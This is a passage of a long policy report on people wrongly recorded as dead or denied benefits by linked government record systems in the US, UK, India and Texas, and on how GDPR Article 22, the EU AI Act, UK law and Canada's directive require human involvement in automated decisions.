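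The SSA then sends the Death Master File to the agencies that collect federal taxes and run Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Since December 2023 it has also had to give the full file to the Treasury for Do Not Pay, a system that federal agencies use to avoid improper payments. Credit bureaus, banks and insurers also subscribe to updates. Kiplinger describes one entry leading Medicare to end a person's cover, banks to lock accounts and credit bureaus to freeze credit cards.

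Many of these bodies have reason to treat the file as authoritative, because in 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to check it before awarding federal money, as Carey reported for Federal News Network. But when auditors wanted the SSA to add missing deaths to the file, SSA officials replied that they recorded deaths to run the SSA's programmes, not those of other agencies, according to an earlier audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General.

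#### How the SSA corrects a false death

A person wrongly recorded as dead must go to a local Social Security office with original proof of identity, because the SSA does not correct death records by telephone or online. SSA policy requires the technician to record the source of the false report, the reason for it, the evidence for removing it, the proof of identity and the date of the interview. The technician then removes the death from the Numident, which also removes it from the Death Master File, and updates the payment records.

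The SSA also gives the person a letter explaining the error. Its computers distributed the false record automatically, but she has to do much of the work of getting the copies removed, by showing the letter to her bank, doctors, credit bureaus and anyone else who still has the old entry.

The auditors checked a random sample of 175 corrections, and technicians had followed the rules in 95 of them. In 78 cases, or 45%, they had not recorded why the SSA had listed the person as dead, why they had removed the entry, or both. In 61 of these, the required screen had no note. If another death report arrives for one of these people, the next technician may not know that the last one was false. The SSA also can't work out which sources cause the most errors.

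In another two cases, technicians had corrected the death record but had not updated the payment record to restore any benefits. The same share of all 24,219 people would be about 280, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The SSA owns the register and pays the benefit, so the same technician could have done both jobs, but correcting the death record did not automatically restart the payment.

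The auditors traced some of the missing notes to the SSA's instructions. The SSA has a policy for cases where a person recorded as dead is found to be alive, and a separate procedure for correcting the record. The procedure includes the instructions to write the note and update the payment records, but the policy does not refer staff to it. Adding a cross-reference might prevent many of these failures.

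The sample in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026) may make the process look better than it is for claimants, because it included only people whose false death records the SSA had already removed. The audit also does not report how long the corrections took. Adrienne Wells-Chapman of Atlanta, who was recovering from heart failure, lost her benefits and ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills after the SSA recorded her as dead. She had contacted the agency repeatedly without success by the time WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026) appeared, two days after the date of the audit. The SSA said it was looking into the matter but did not explain the original error.

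The SSA is also under pressure to stop payments quickly. Its Office of the Inspector General found that discrepancies in states' death reports led to $327 million in improper payments (*State Death Report Discrepancies Led to $327M in Improper Payments*, 2025). The low error rate helps justify stopping a pension as soon as a death report arrives, but only if the agency quickly restores payments to the few people who turn out to be alive.

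### Barbara Skedd

In May 2026 Barbara Skedd, a 74-year-old from Ibstock in the English Midlands, opened a letter from her district council addressed to her executors. It offered condolences on her death and said the council wanted to update its council tax records. She then found that her state pension, Pension Credit, Personal Independence Payment and Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit had all stopped. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays all four, so a single wrong entry could cut off her whole income. Liberal England's *Franz Kafka in North West Leicestershire* (2026), a blog post quoting the BBC's interview with her, reports that she had no money for food or petrol.

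Skedd contacted the DWP several times, and it told her that an officer would have to visit to confirm she was alive. "I'm talking to you," she replied. "What more proof do you need?" The DWP does need some proof, because a relative could impersonate a dead pensioner to keep collecting the pension. But while she waited, she lived only on help from friends and family. The DWP could have checked her identity in some other way or made an emergency payment until the officer arrived.

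The council said it had sent its standard letter after the DWP wrongly told it that the woman had died, according to Rambler's *Женщина узнала о своей смерти из письма*, a Russian news report based on the BBC's. The DWP apologised for an "administrative error" and said it had restored all her payments. They had started again after almost two weeks.

An "administrative error" could be a clerk's mistake or software matching a death report to the wrong person, and the DWP has not said which it was. It fixed the payments after the officer's visit, but Skedd said she had received no explanation. The cause matters because, if the false report came from another body, correcting the DWP's copy might not stop the same report from arriving again.

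Staff at the organisations that copy an entry may know even less about it. Mildred Rapley, an 84-year-old from Stevenage, received a similar letter from her council, offering condolences and asking for £168.20 in overpaid housing benefit. The Comet, a local newspaper, reported that the employee who had signed the letter could not explain the mistake when Rapley called.

### Two pensions in Odisha

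Belamati Bhuyan, a 75-year-old widow in Sambalpur, in the Indian state of Odisha, says she went two years without her pension. According to The New Indian Express, the trouble began in 2024, when she was in hospital and could not collect her money. After she recovered, she went to the municipal office and learned that official records listed her as dead. She told the officials she was alive, but when she applied for a new pension about five months later, the application failed because the records still listed her as dead.

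Applying again after a bad decision may put the case before a different official, but this does not help when that official checks the same record. Bhuyan had to persuade someone to correct the entry, and she says none of the officials she approached did so.

The city's commissioner disputed part of her account. He said the evidence did not, at first sight, support the claim that officials had declared her dead and removed her from the list of beneficiaries. He could not check her payment history that day because the online portal was down for maintenance, but he promised to verify the records once it was working again. Nobody had restored her pension by the time the newspaper published its story.

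It is unclear whether a clerk or a computer made the first mistake in Bhuyan's case. If her account is right, someone may have assumed she had died because she was absent from the payment office. Her household kept receiving subsidised rice, perhaps because the error did not reach the ration system or because the ration depended on her niece's record.

Another Odisha woman, Mandodari Sahu of Ganjam district, lost her monthly pension for eight months after official records listed her as dead. *Declared Dead In Official Records, Ganjam Woman Loses Pension For Eight Months* (Sahoo, 2026) blames administrative negligence, which points to people more than software, but does not identify who made the entry.

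### The burden of correction

In *The Digital Cage* (2018), the Dutch researchers Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters examined how the design of the Dutch civil registry can shut people out of public services they have a right to. Municipalities maintain this register of residents, and agencies across the government rely on it. In a 2020 article, *Administrative Errors and the Burden of Correction and Consequence*, Widlak and Peeters argue that information technology worsens the effects of ordinary bureaucratic mistakes.

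The burden of correction is the work of getting a mistake put right, and the burden of consequence is what the person suffers because of the mistake. For Skedd, the first included her calls to the DWP and the wait for an officer, and the second included two weeks without an income. An agency can relieve one burden without relieving the other. The DWP could have paid Skedd immediately while it spent a month finding out what had gone wrong. The SSA can correct a death record in one visit and still leave the person with a cancelled insurance policy.

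Before agencies linked their records, a clerk's mistake usually affected one office's files, and the same office could correct it. When records are linked, the mistake is copied to other agencies automatically, but the person often has to ask each one to correct it. She may not know which agencies have the wrong entry until they refuse her something.

In *Rectifying inaccurate personal data*, the Dutch Municipality of Schagen tells residents that they must prove an entry in the population register is wrong, using original documents such as a birth certificate. This is reasonable for a date of birth, because the resident probably has the certificate. Proving a mistake is much harder when it came from a report that only the government has seen. Vera can prove that she is alive, but without seeing the dead man's papers she cannot show that the registrar swapped two digits.

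Some people also struggle to get an entry in the first place. Robben, Peeters and Widlak (2024), in *Burdens on the gateway to the state*, used 61 interviews to study how homeless people register with municipalities in Belgium and the Netherlands. They found that eligible people can struggle to register even when the formal rules are clear. Anyone missing from the population register may then have trouble claiming any service that depends on it.

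This research explains how people get trapped, but it does not measure how often that happens. The Court of Audit also concluded that people can rarely undo a register error on their own. It found improvements as well. For example, the Dutch Land Registry was helping people and businesses solve problems and correct errors in its records.

### A loop inside one agency in Texas

People can also get stuck when a single agency takes the application, decides it and answers the telephone. Just before Christmas 2022, Robert Austin and his young daughter were living in his car in El Paso, Texas. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) for his daughter. The state refused him, although both of them qualified. Each time he called to ask why, he ended up in the same telephone loop and could not reach anyone who could explain the decision.

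This account comes from The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article against automated benefit decisions. The article says lawyers at Texas RioGrande Legal Aid traced the problem to the state's automated eligibility system, but does not identify the fault in Austin's case or say who, if anyone, fixed it. The evidence about the system itself is stronger.

The Texas Health and Human Services Commission decides claims using the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS), which the consulting firm Deloitte developed. In January 2024 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. The National Health Law Program's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that faults in TIERS harmed hundreds of thousands of people on Medicaid. Upturn (2024), one of the groups, gave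 examples in a supplement. It said TIERS had removed some people from Medicaid without processing the renewal forms they had returned, and had miscalculated how long some women's cover should last after childbirth.

These are campaigners' allegations, and Deloitte called the complaint "without merit", according to Axios' *Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges* (2024). But the commission's own employees had raised similar concerns in 2023, when anonymous staff wrote to its head that about 80,000 eligible people had lost their cover by mistake (The Texas Tribune, 2023). The commission acknowledged "some cases" but did not confirm the number. The Texas Tribune's *Federal complaint faults Texas Medicaid software glitches for removal errors* (2024) also describes a staff letter listing more than 20 active problems with the system. Texas Standard, a public radio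 programme, later reported that at least 90,000 people had been wrongly removed and that the state had restored their cover.

A fault of this kind could trap someone like Austin even if the agency answered every call. Suppose the software fails to register that an applicant has sent a form. It refuses the claim and gives "missing information" as the reason. The call handler sees the same message and advises him to send the form again. If the fault is still there, the software won't register the second form either. To help him, the handler needs access to the original documents, the authority to approve the claim without the software, and a way to report the fault to someone who can repair it.

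Repairing the software can help more people than correcting claims one at a time. Once Texas had identified the faults, it could restore cover for tens of thousands of people, including many who had never complained. But someone has to recognise that individual complaints share a cause. The staff who wrote the letters seem to have done so, although they felt they had to remain anonymous or go to the head of the agency.

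Using an outside contractor can make it harder to find someone responsible. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026), an investigation into Michigan's eligibility system, found that the system had wrongly refused Medicaid to disabled people or given them more limited cover. Marie Noon, a disabled woman, got the state's refusal of her application overturned with an attorney's help. But Deloitte, which runs that system too, said it had found no faults causing routine denials, and that states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan's health department said it knew of no widespread problem.

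In 2026 Texans have also had to wait much longer for a person to look at their claims. The Medicaid backlog grew from about 1,600 applications in January to more than 210,000 by August, according to KERA's *Texas' Medicaid application backlog grows to more than 210,000, state data shows* (2026). The median processing time rose from almost 50 days to about 70. An advocate who follows the programme blamed new federal rules and an old system that relies heavily on staff entering data by hand. The same 6,000 workers also process food stamp applications. The Texas Tribune's *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low* (2026) reports that the state decided 64% of those applications on time in September, compared with 91% a year earlier.

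The commission says the new rules require a thorough review of each case. It has a financial reason to be careful, since Texas could have to pay more than $700 million towards food stamps unless it makes fewer payment errors. But for an applicant who needs food, a careful review that starts after two months may be little better than a wrong refusal. More human involvement will not get people out of these loops unless the agency has enough staff to provide it.

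### An official who can correct, pay and notify

Vera's problem would end if one named official could get the register corrected, restore her pension and notify every organisation that had copied the entry. The official should restore the pension first, because Vera needs the money while the registrar investigates. The official should also flag the pension record so that Sunday's comparison sends an alert instead of stopping the payment. After the registrar corrects the entry, the official should check that the insurer and the bank have updated their records, and keep a note of the cause in case the false report returns.

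The official would have enough power if she could require each body to investigate by a deadline and order the pension agency to pay in the meantime. She would also need one point of contact in each body and a list of everyone who received the entry. She would not need permission to edit every database, because registrars have a legal duty to keep their records accurate and an outsider who could change them might introduce new mistakes.

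In the Netherlands, the government's identity data service includes the Mistakes in Government Records Reporting Office (MFO). It helps people, businesses and government bodies correct errors in government registers, according to the Municipality of Leudal's *Adjusting incorrect personal data*. Municipalities normally have four weeks to decide on a correction. The Municipality of Heerlen's *Update data in basic registration of persons* refers residents to the MFO if the municipality refuses to make the change or if this takes too long, for example because they are receiving fines based on the wrong data.

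This gives people somewhere to go when the body that keeps the register will not help. But the two municipalities describe an office that assists with corrections, and mention no power to make another agency restart a payment or cancel a fine. They also give no figures on how many errors the MFO resolves or how quickly, so their account does not show whether the approach works.

Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, saw no need for a separate body to fix mistakes, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. She wanted officials across the city's administration to accept that people make mistakes, take on the burden of proof, and repair the damage as far as possible. This could spare people a visit to yet another office, but it works less well when the mistake is in a national register, because city officials cannot correct the entry or restore a state pension.

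In Britain, people may have to rely on an ombudsman after the damage is done. An elderly woman lost three years of help with her housing costs because the Pension Service failed to send a computerised prompt that would have made the local council start her housing benefit claim. Her family spent five years trying to get the Pension Service to correct the mistake. It looked at the complaint properly only after she had died aged 90, and then refused compensation because she was no longer alive. The family received £26,000 after an investigation, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Service investigation finds Pension Service mistake*. An official with the ombudsman's ability to look across both bodies could have sent the missing prompt years earlier.

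Of these arrangements, the SSA's comes closest to giving one official the necessary powers. A technician can correct the death record and restart the benefit, and auditors found a failure to restore payments in only two of the 175 cases they reviewed. The SSA would still have to take over notifying banks, insurers and other agencies directly. Kiplinger advises people whose cases stall to contact their member of Congress, whose staff can press an agency for an answer.

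The main objection to letting one official change a pensioner's status from dead to alive in several databases is the risk of fraud. A dishonest official or a convincing impostor could restart payments for someone who has died. That risk justifies checking identity in person and having a second official approve the change. But the agency should not leave a living pensioner without money for weeks, since it could make a small emergency payment as soon as she passes a basic identity check.

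Cost is a weaker objection for death records. If an official spent a full working day on each of the 12,504 false death records that the SSA found in 2025, the work would take about 57 people, assuming 220 working days a year. Wrong addresses, incomes and family details are probably far more common and harder to disprove, so a service covering every register would need many more staff.

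## When the law requires a human in the decision

An agency might give Vera an official with those powers because it thinks pensioners deserve one. In some places the law also requires a person to make the decision, or to be available after software has made it. How much such a rule helps Vera depends on what triggers it, what it requires the agency to do, what exceptions it has, and what remedy she has if the agency breaks it.

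The rules on when a human must be involved differ a great deal. Under European and UK data protection law, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act applies according to the kind of software and its purpose, and Canada's federal directive according to how much harm a decision could do. A system can therefore be covered by one of these rules but not the others.

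### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so an agency must comply even if nobody objects.

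The effect of a benefits decision is usually easy to establish. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, gives the allocation of welfare benefits or housing as an example of a decision with legal effects. By the same reasoning, refusing, reducing or suspending Vera's pension would count. Most targeted advertising would not count, because it rarely affects people enough.

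The word "solely" causes more argument. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is solely automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change the result is meaningfully involved. If software refuses Vera's rent supplement and posts the letter, Article 22 applies. It probably also applies if an official clicks "accept" on a list of 200 refusals without opening a file. It does not apply if the software reports a missing payslip and an official telephones the employer before refusing the claim, because a person has then taken the decision.

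An agency may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. The contract exception hardly fits a statutory pension. Consent is also doubtful, because a claimant who needs the money for rent is not free to refuse. Benefit agencies therefore rely mainly on laws that authorise automated decisions.

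Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions. In those cases, Vera could have a person review the decision, give her own point of view and contest the result. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must supply the safeguards. An explanatory recital to the GDPR lists human intervention among them, but recitals, unlike articles, are not binding. The strength of Vera's right to human review therefore depends partly on what her own parliament wrote.

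Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use special category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin and religion. The agency needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. A decision on Vera's old-age pension requires no health data, but a decision on a disability supplement would.

The agency must also tell the claimant that it takes solely automated decisions, give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences. If it breaks these rules, she can complain to the data protection authority, go to court, and claim compensation for any damage. The authority can order changes and impose fines, though EU countries may exempt public bodies from fines. These remedies don't settle whether she is owed a pension, so she still needs a benefit appeal for that.

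Some protection remains when Article 22 does not apply. A person can object to a public authority's use of her data for a task in the public interest, and the authority must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that someone has to consider the objection, which amounts to a kind of human review. But the reviewer might consider only whether the agency's practice is justified, and not Vera's missing payslip.

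### A score that another body relies on

A bank or agency may have an official sign every decision while relying on a score from another organisation. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general description, withholding the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

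The court held that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. It also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have had to give the woman the explanation required in Article 22 cases.

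The ruling concerned contracts, but the reasoning seems to carry over to benefits. Suppose a tax authority scores pensioners for the likelihood of undeclared income, and the pension agency suspends the pensions of nearly everyone who scores above 80 out of 100, with an official signing each suspension. Under SCHUFA, the tax authority may already have taken a solely automated decision when it produced the score. If so, it would have to justify that decision under one of the exceptions.

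The court did not set a threshold for "strongly". If officials suspend 99 of every 100 people with a high score, they may be relying heavily on the score, or the score may be accurate and they may have investigated all 100 cases carefully. To tell which, a court would need to know what the officials looked at before they agreed with the score.

In September 2025, an Austrian court considered whether a public employment service was making solely automated decisions by using a system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to Shoosmiths, the controls that counted against that conclusion included training advisers to make their own assessments, having people routinely check the results and discussing the results with jobseekers. An agency can therefore use a score and stay outside Article 22 if its officials have enough freedom to disagree with it.

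### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have described solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban and make it easier to use automated decisions.

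The Commission also wanted to settle when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under its proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. A strict reading of "necessary" would rule out automation in such cases.

EU governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected most of this. A first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed the proposal and welcomed the move. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions. It appears to keep the point about contracts, and adds that a controller choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

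The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The changes it describes cover matters such as pseudonymised data, excessive requests and cookies, but not Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 stays in force until both institutions adopt a final text.

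The outcome of the dispute may affect benefits less than readers might expect. Even the Commission's version still required that a law authorise the decision or that one of the other conditions apply, and the contract change would rarely affect a statutory pension. That change would matter more to people dealing with lenders, insurers and private landlords.

### What changed in the UK

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, and the government brought them into force on 5 February 2026.

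Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health or reliability. A clerk who approves a risk score may therefore find it harder to show meaningful involvement than one who works from payslips.

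The bigger change is that the prohibition now mainly covers significant decisions based wholly or partly on special category data. For these, an agency still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. For other decisions, an agency can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including a task in the public interest.

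Whenever the agency takes a significant decision by software alone, it must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whether or not health data were involved.

The change moves the human from before the decision to after it. Shoosmiths points out that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to involve a person in the decision, because doing so took them outside Article 22. That incentive has largely gone for decisions that don't use special category data. If software wrongly suspends Vera's pension, the suspension may now comply with data protection law as long as she can reach a person afterwards. The families in HMRC's Child Benefit checks could also reach a person after they had lost the money.

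The change may affect benefits less than it appears to, because older statutes already let officials use computers to make many decisions, and those statutes still set their own limits. The new articles make the biggest difference where no such statute exists.

Ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and which decisions count as significant. This power could give agencies certainty, but a minister could also use it to declare minimal review sufficient.

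The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had planned to consult on draft guidance in autumn 2025, but Shoosmiths, a law firm, reported in January that the draft was late. The firm interpreted the law at that time as requiring human review to be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. A claimant can complain to the ICO if an agency denies her the safeguards, and can seek compensation if she suffers damage.

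### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. A system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision in every case.

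An exception covers systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts Vera's scanned documents into folders could qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agency could not rely on it for software that predicts which pensioners are likely to have undeclared income.

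Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence points against it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
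- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An official needs these abilities, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not require her to use them on every claim. The oversight has to match the risk, the context and how independently the system operates. An agency could argue that an official on the loop is enough. Vera might get no individual review under the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if the software alone decided her claim.

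The deployer, the body that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it finds a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. A public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and must tell people when it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case.

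A person affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can also complain to the authority that supervises the market in AI systems. The Act does not give her a right to have a person retake the decision.

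These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The AI part of the omnibus package passed on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Claimants may wait longer where an agency already has the system, because the 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

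#### Systems that may not count as AI

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. A recital excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction methods.

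Varma's test for old-age pensions probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, because people chose its two variables and wrote down what follows from each answer. People also wrote the rules for Robodebt's income averaging and New Zealand's automatic deadline, so the Act might not have applied to either of them if they had run in Europe.

It is less clear whether older expert systems, which use facts and rules that specialists have encoded, count as AI. Software that only executes a fixed list of instructions probably does not, but software that works out new conclusions from encoded knowledge may, even without machine learning. A large benefits program could contain both kinds.

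Fixed rules are easier to check than a trained model, and this is the usual defence of the exclusion. It justifies different technical tests, but it is a weaker reason for different protection, because a mistake that leaves a pensioner unable to pay her rent harms her just as much when a simple program makes it. For the excluded systems, she has to rely on data protection law, benefit law and her right of appeal.

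### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, including rule-based programs, so it does not need to define AI. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, introduced it in 2019. The directive binds federal departments but not the provinces, which run most social assistance.

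Before a department uses a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about matters such as the kind of decision, the people affected, the data, and how far the effects can be undone. The tool scores the answers and converts the score into one of four impact levels.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected impact | May the system decide without a person? |
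|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely to be reversible | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

At the two higher levels, the department must also set specific points in the process where people intervene. Other duties, such as peer review, increase with the level too.

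The department can lower a system's score through safeguards. It earns points for steps such as consulting specialists and testing the data, and if it earns at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. Suppose a system for reducing pension supplements has a raw score of 58%, which puts it at Level III, so an official must decide every reduction. The deduction lowers the score to about 49%, which puts the system at Level II and allows it to reduce Vera's supplement without an official's decision.

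There is a case for this, because good testing may prevent more mistakes than a tired official would catch. But if the software gets her claim wrong, Vera is harmed as much as before. The department fills in the questionnaire itself and has a financial interest in scoring below the threshold. It must publish the results, so outsiders can at least question its answers.

The Directive is a government policy, not a statute. It gives claimants no separate right to a human reviewer, but the department has to tell them what recourse they already have. The Treasury Board can act against a department that ignores the Directive, but a claimant who wants her money back still has to use the ordinary review or appeal.

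The three approaches lead to quite different answers when applied to systems that governments and insurers have used, assuming that each system ran in a place where the rule applied.

| System | GDPR Article 22 | High-risk duties in the AI Act | Canadian Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma's automated old-age pensions | Applies, so a law must authorise the decisions | Probably do not apply, because people fixed the rules | Applies, probably at a low level |
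| MiDAS fraud findings with no staff involved | Applies | Probably do not apply if the software only followed fixed rules | Applies, probably at Level III or IV |
| HMRC's first large set of Child Benefit suspensions | Arguable, because staff suspended each payment but no longer checked the wage record first | Probably do not apply to simple data matching | Applies if the match assisted the official's judgement |

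### Selecting a claim or deciding it

The rules above are harder to apply to the model that Britain's DWP is testing to pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. They all deal mainly with decisions, and the DWP says that its staff, not the model, make those.

Dame Sarah Healey, the DWP's permanent secretary, describes the model as a way to help officials prioritise, IBTimes UK reported. She says existing safeguards and equality standards will apply to the trial, and that the DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The DWP keeps some criteria secret so that people cannot learn how to avoid a review.

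The DWP takes a similar view of its new power to have banks flag accounts that may break a benefit's rules, for example because of undeclared savings. A flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", according to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. In both cases, the department treats the data as a reason to investigate, and its staff decide what the facts are.

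#### How many reviews find nothing

The department's own figures match the Administrative Fairness Lab's complaint that only 21% of reviews find an error. By March 2025 staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found errors in 243,600 of them, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The errors include underpayments, so some of these claimants were owed money.

The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 24% the next year and 20% in 2024–25, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to 924,000 a year. The 20% was below the DWP's expectation, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). These reviews took place before the trial, so the low rate of errors found could be an argument for trying a model.

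On the DWP's figures, the financial case for the reviews is strong. The department says they saved £901 million in 2024–25, or about £975 per review. That total depends partly on an estimate of how long each overpayment would have continued if nobody had found it, and it leaves out the time claimants spend gathering evidence.

A better model could reduce that burden. If the DWP reviews 900,000 claims and 20% are wrong, it finds 180,000 errors and puts 720,000 people with correct claims through a review. If a model raised the share of reviewed claims that were wrong to 40%, the department could find the same 180,000 errors with 450,000 reviews. Only 270,000 people with correct claims would then be reviewed, 450,000 fewer than before. But if the department kept doing 900,000 reviews, it would find twice as many errors and still review 540,000 people whose claims were correct.

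#### Who gets picked

If a claimant picked for review misses the 14-day deadline for evidence, the DWP can suspend and eventually end her claim. The department insists that the reviews are not fraud investigations. But it will recover any overpayments it finds and may prosecute or impose a penalty where it thinks this appropriate, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group.

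For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They describe the work as the first empirical study of the scheme, and conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about whether the process can stay fair. So few interviews cannot establish how common bad experiences are, but they give some evidence of the burden on claimants, which the savings figures do not measure.

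Critics also worry that the burden will fall unevenly. Since about 2022, the DWP has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reported that the department's own fairness analyses had found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple. The new model is a different tool and may not produce the same disparities.

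A disparity in who is selected for review does not by itself prove unfairness, because error rates may differ between groups. But suppose 20% of claims are wrong among both older and younger people, and the model selects 10% of older claimants for review but only 5% of younger ones. If the model is equally good at spotting errors in both groups, an older person with a correct claim is twice as likely to be reviewed. That difference would remain even if staff decided every case correctly.

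The training data can make such a pattern last. If officials used to review older people more often, they would have found a larger share of the errors in that group than in others. A model trained on those findings could then overestimate the risk of error in older people's claims. Reviewing a random sample of claims, as well as those the model selects, would help the DWP detect this, because the sample would show how often each group's claims are wrong.

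#### Whether the selection counts as a decision

Under UK data protection law, the DWP would owe a claimant the safeguards for solely automated decisions only if selecting her for review is a significant decision and nobody had a meaningful part in making it. The department can argue that the selection is not significant, because asking for evidence is an ordinary part of running a benefit and four in five reviews change nothing. But a claimant who is selected must provide the evidence to keep her income.

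In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined official data to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud or similar offences. A SyRI report did not change anyone's benefit, but the court found that it significantly affected the private life of the person it was about. The court did not decide whether the system amounted to automated decision-making under Article 22. Its ruling does not bind British courts.

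Whether a person selects a claim for review is a separate question from whether a person reviews it. The DWP's promise that staff will decide each case covers only the review. A person may have made the selection if officials look at each claim the model suggests and can decide not to review it, but if they just work down the model's list, the selection is in effect automated.

SCHUFA partly supports the department's position, because the bank's decision usually followed the score, while the result of a case review should follow the claimant's evidence. But if the claimant does not answer, the DWP may stop her payment without finding anything wrong with her claim. The result then follows from her selection for review and a missed deadline, and the official who closes the claim may have contributed very little to the decision.

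Even if the selection counted as a solely automated decision, UK law would now generally allow it unless the model used special category data. Health information could trigger the stricter rule, since some people on Universal Credit receive more because of illness or disability. A claimant cannot easily argue that the model uses such information while the criteria are secret. She could ask for a person to reconsider the selection, but the review of her claim might be over before anyone answered.

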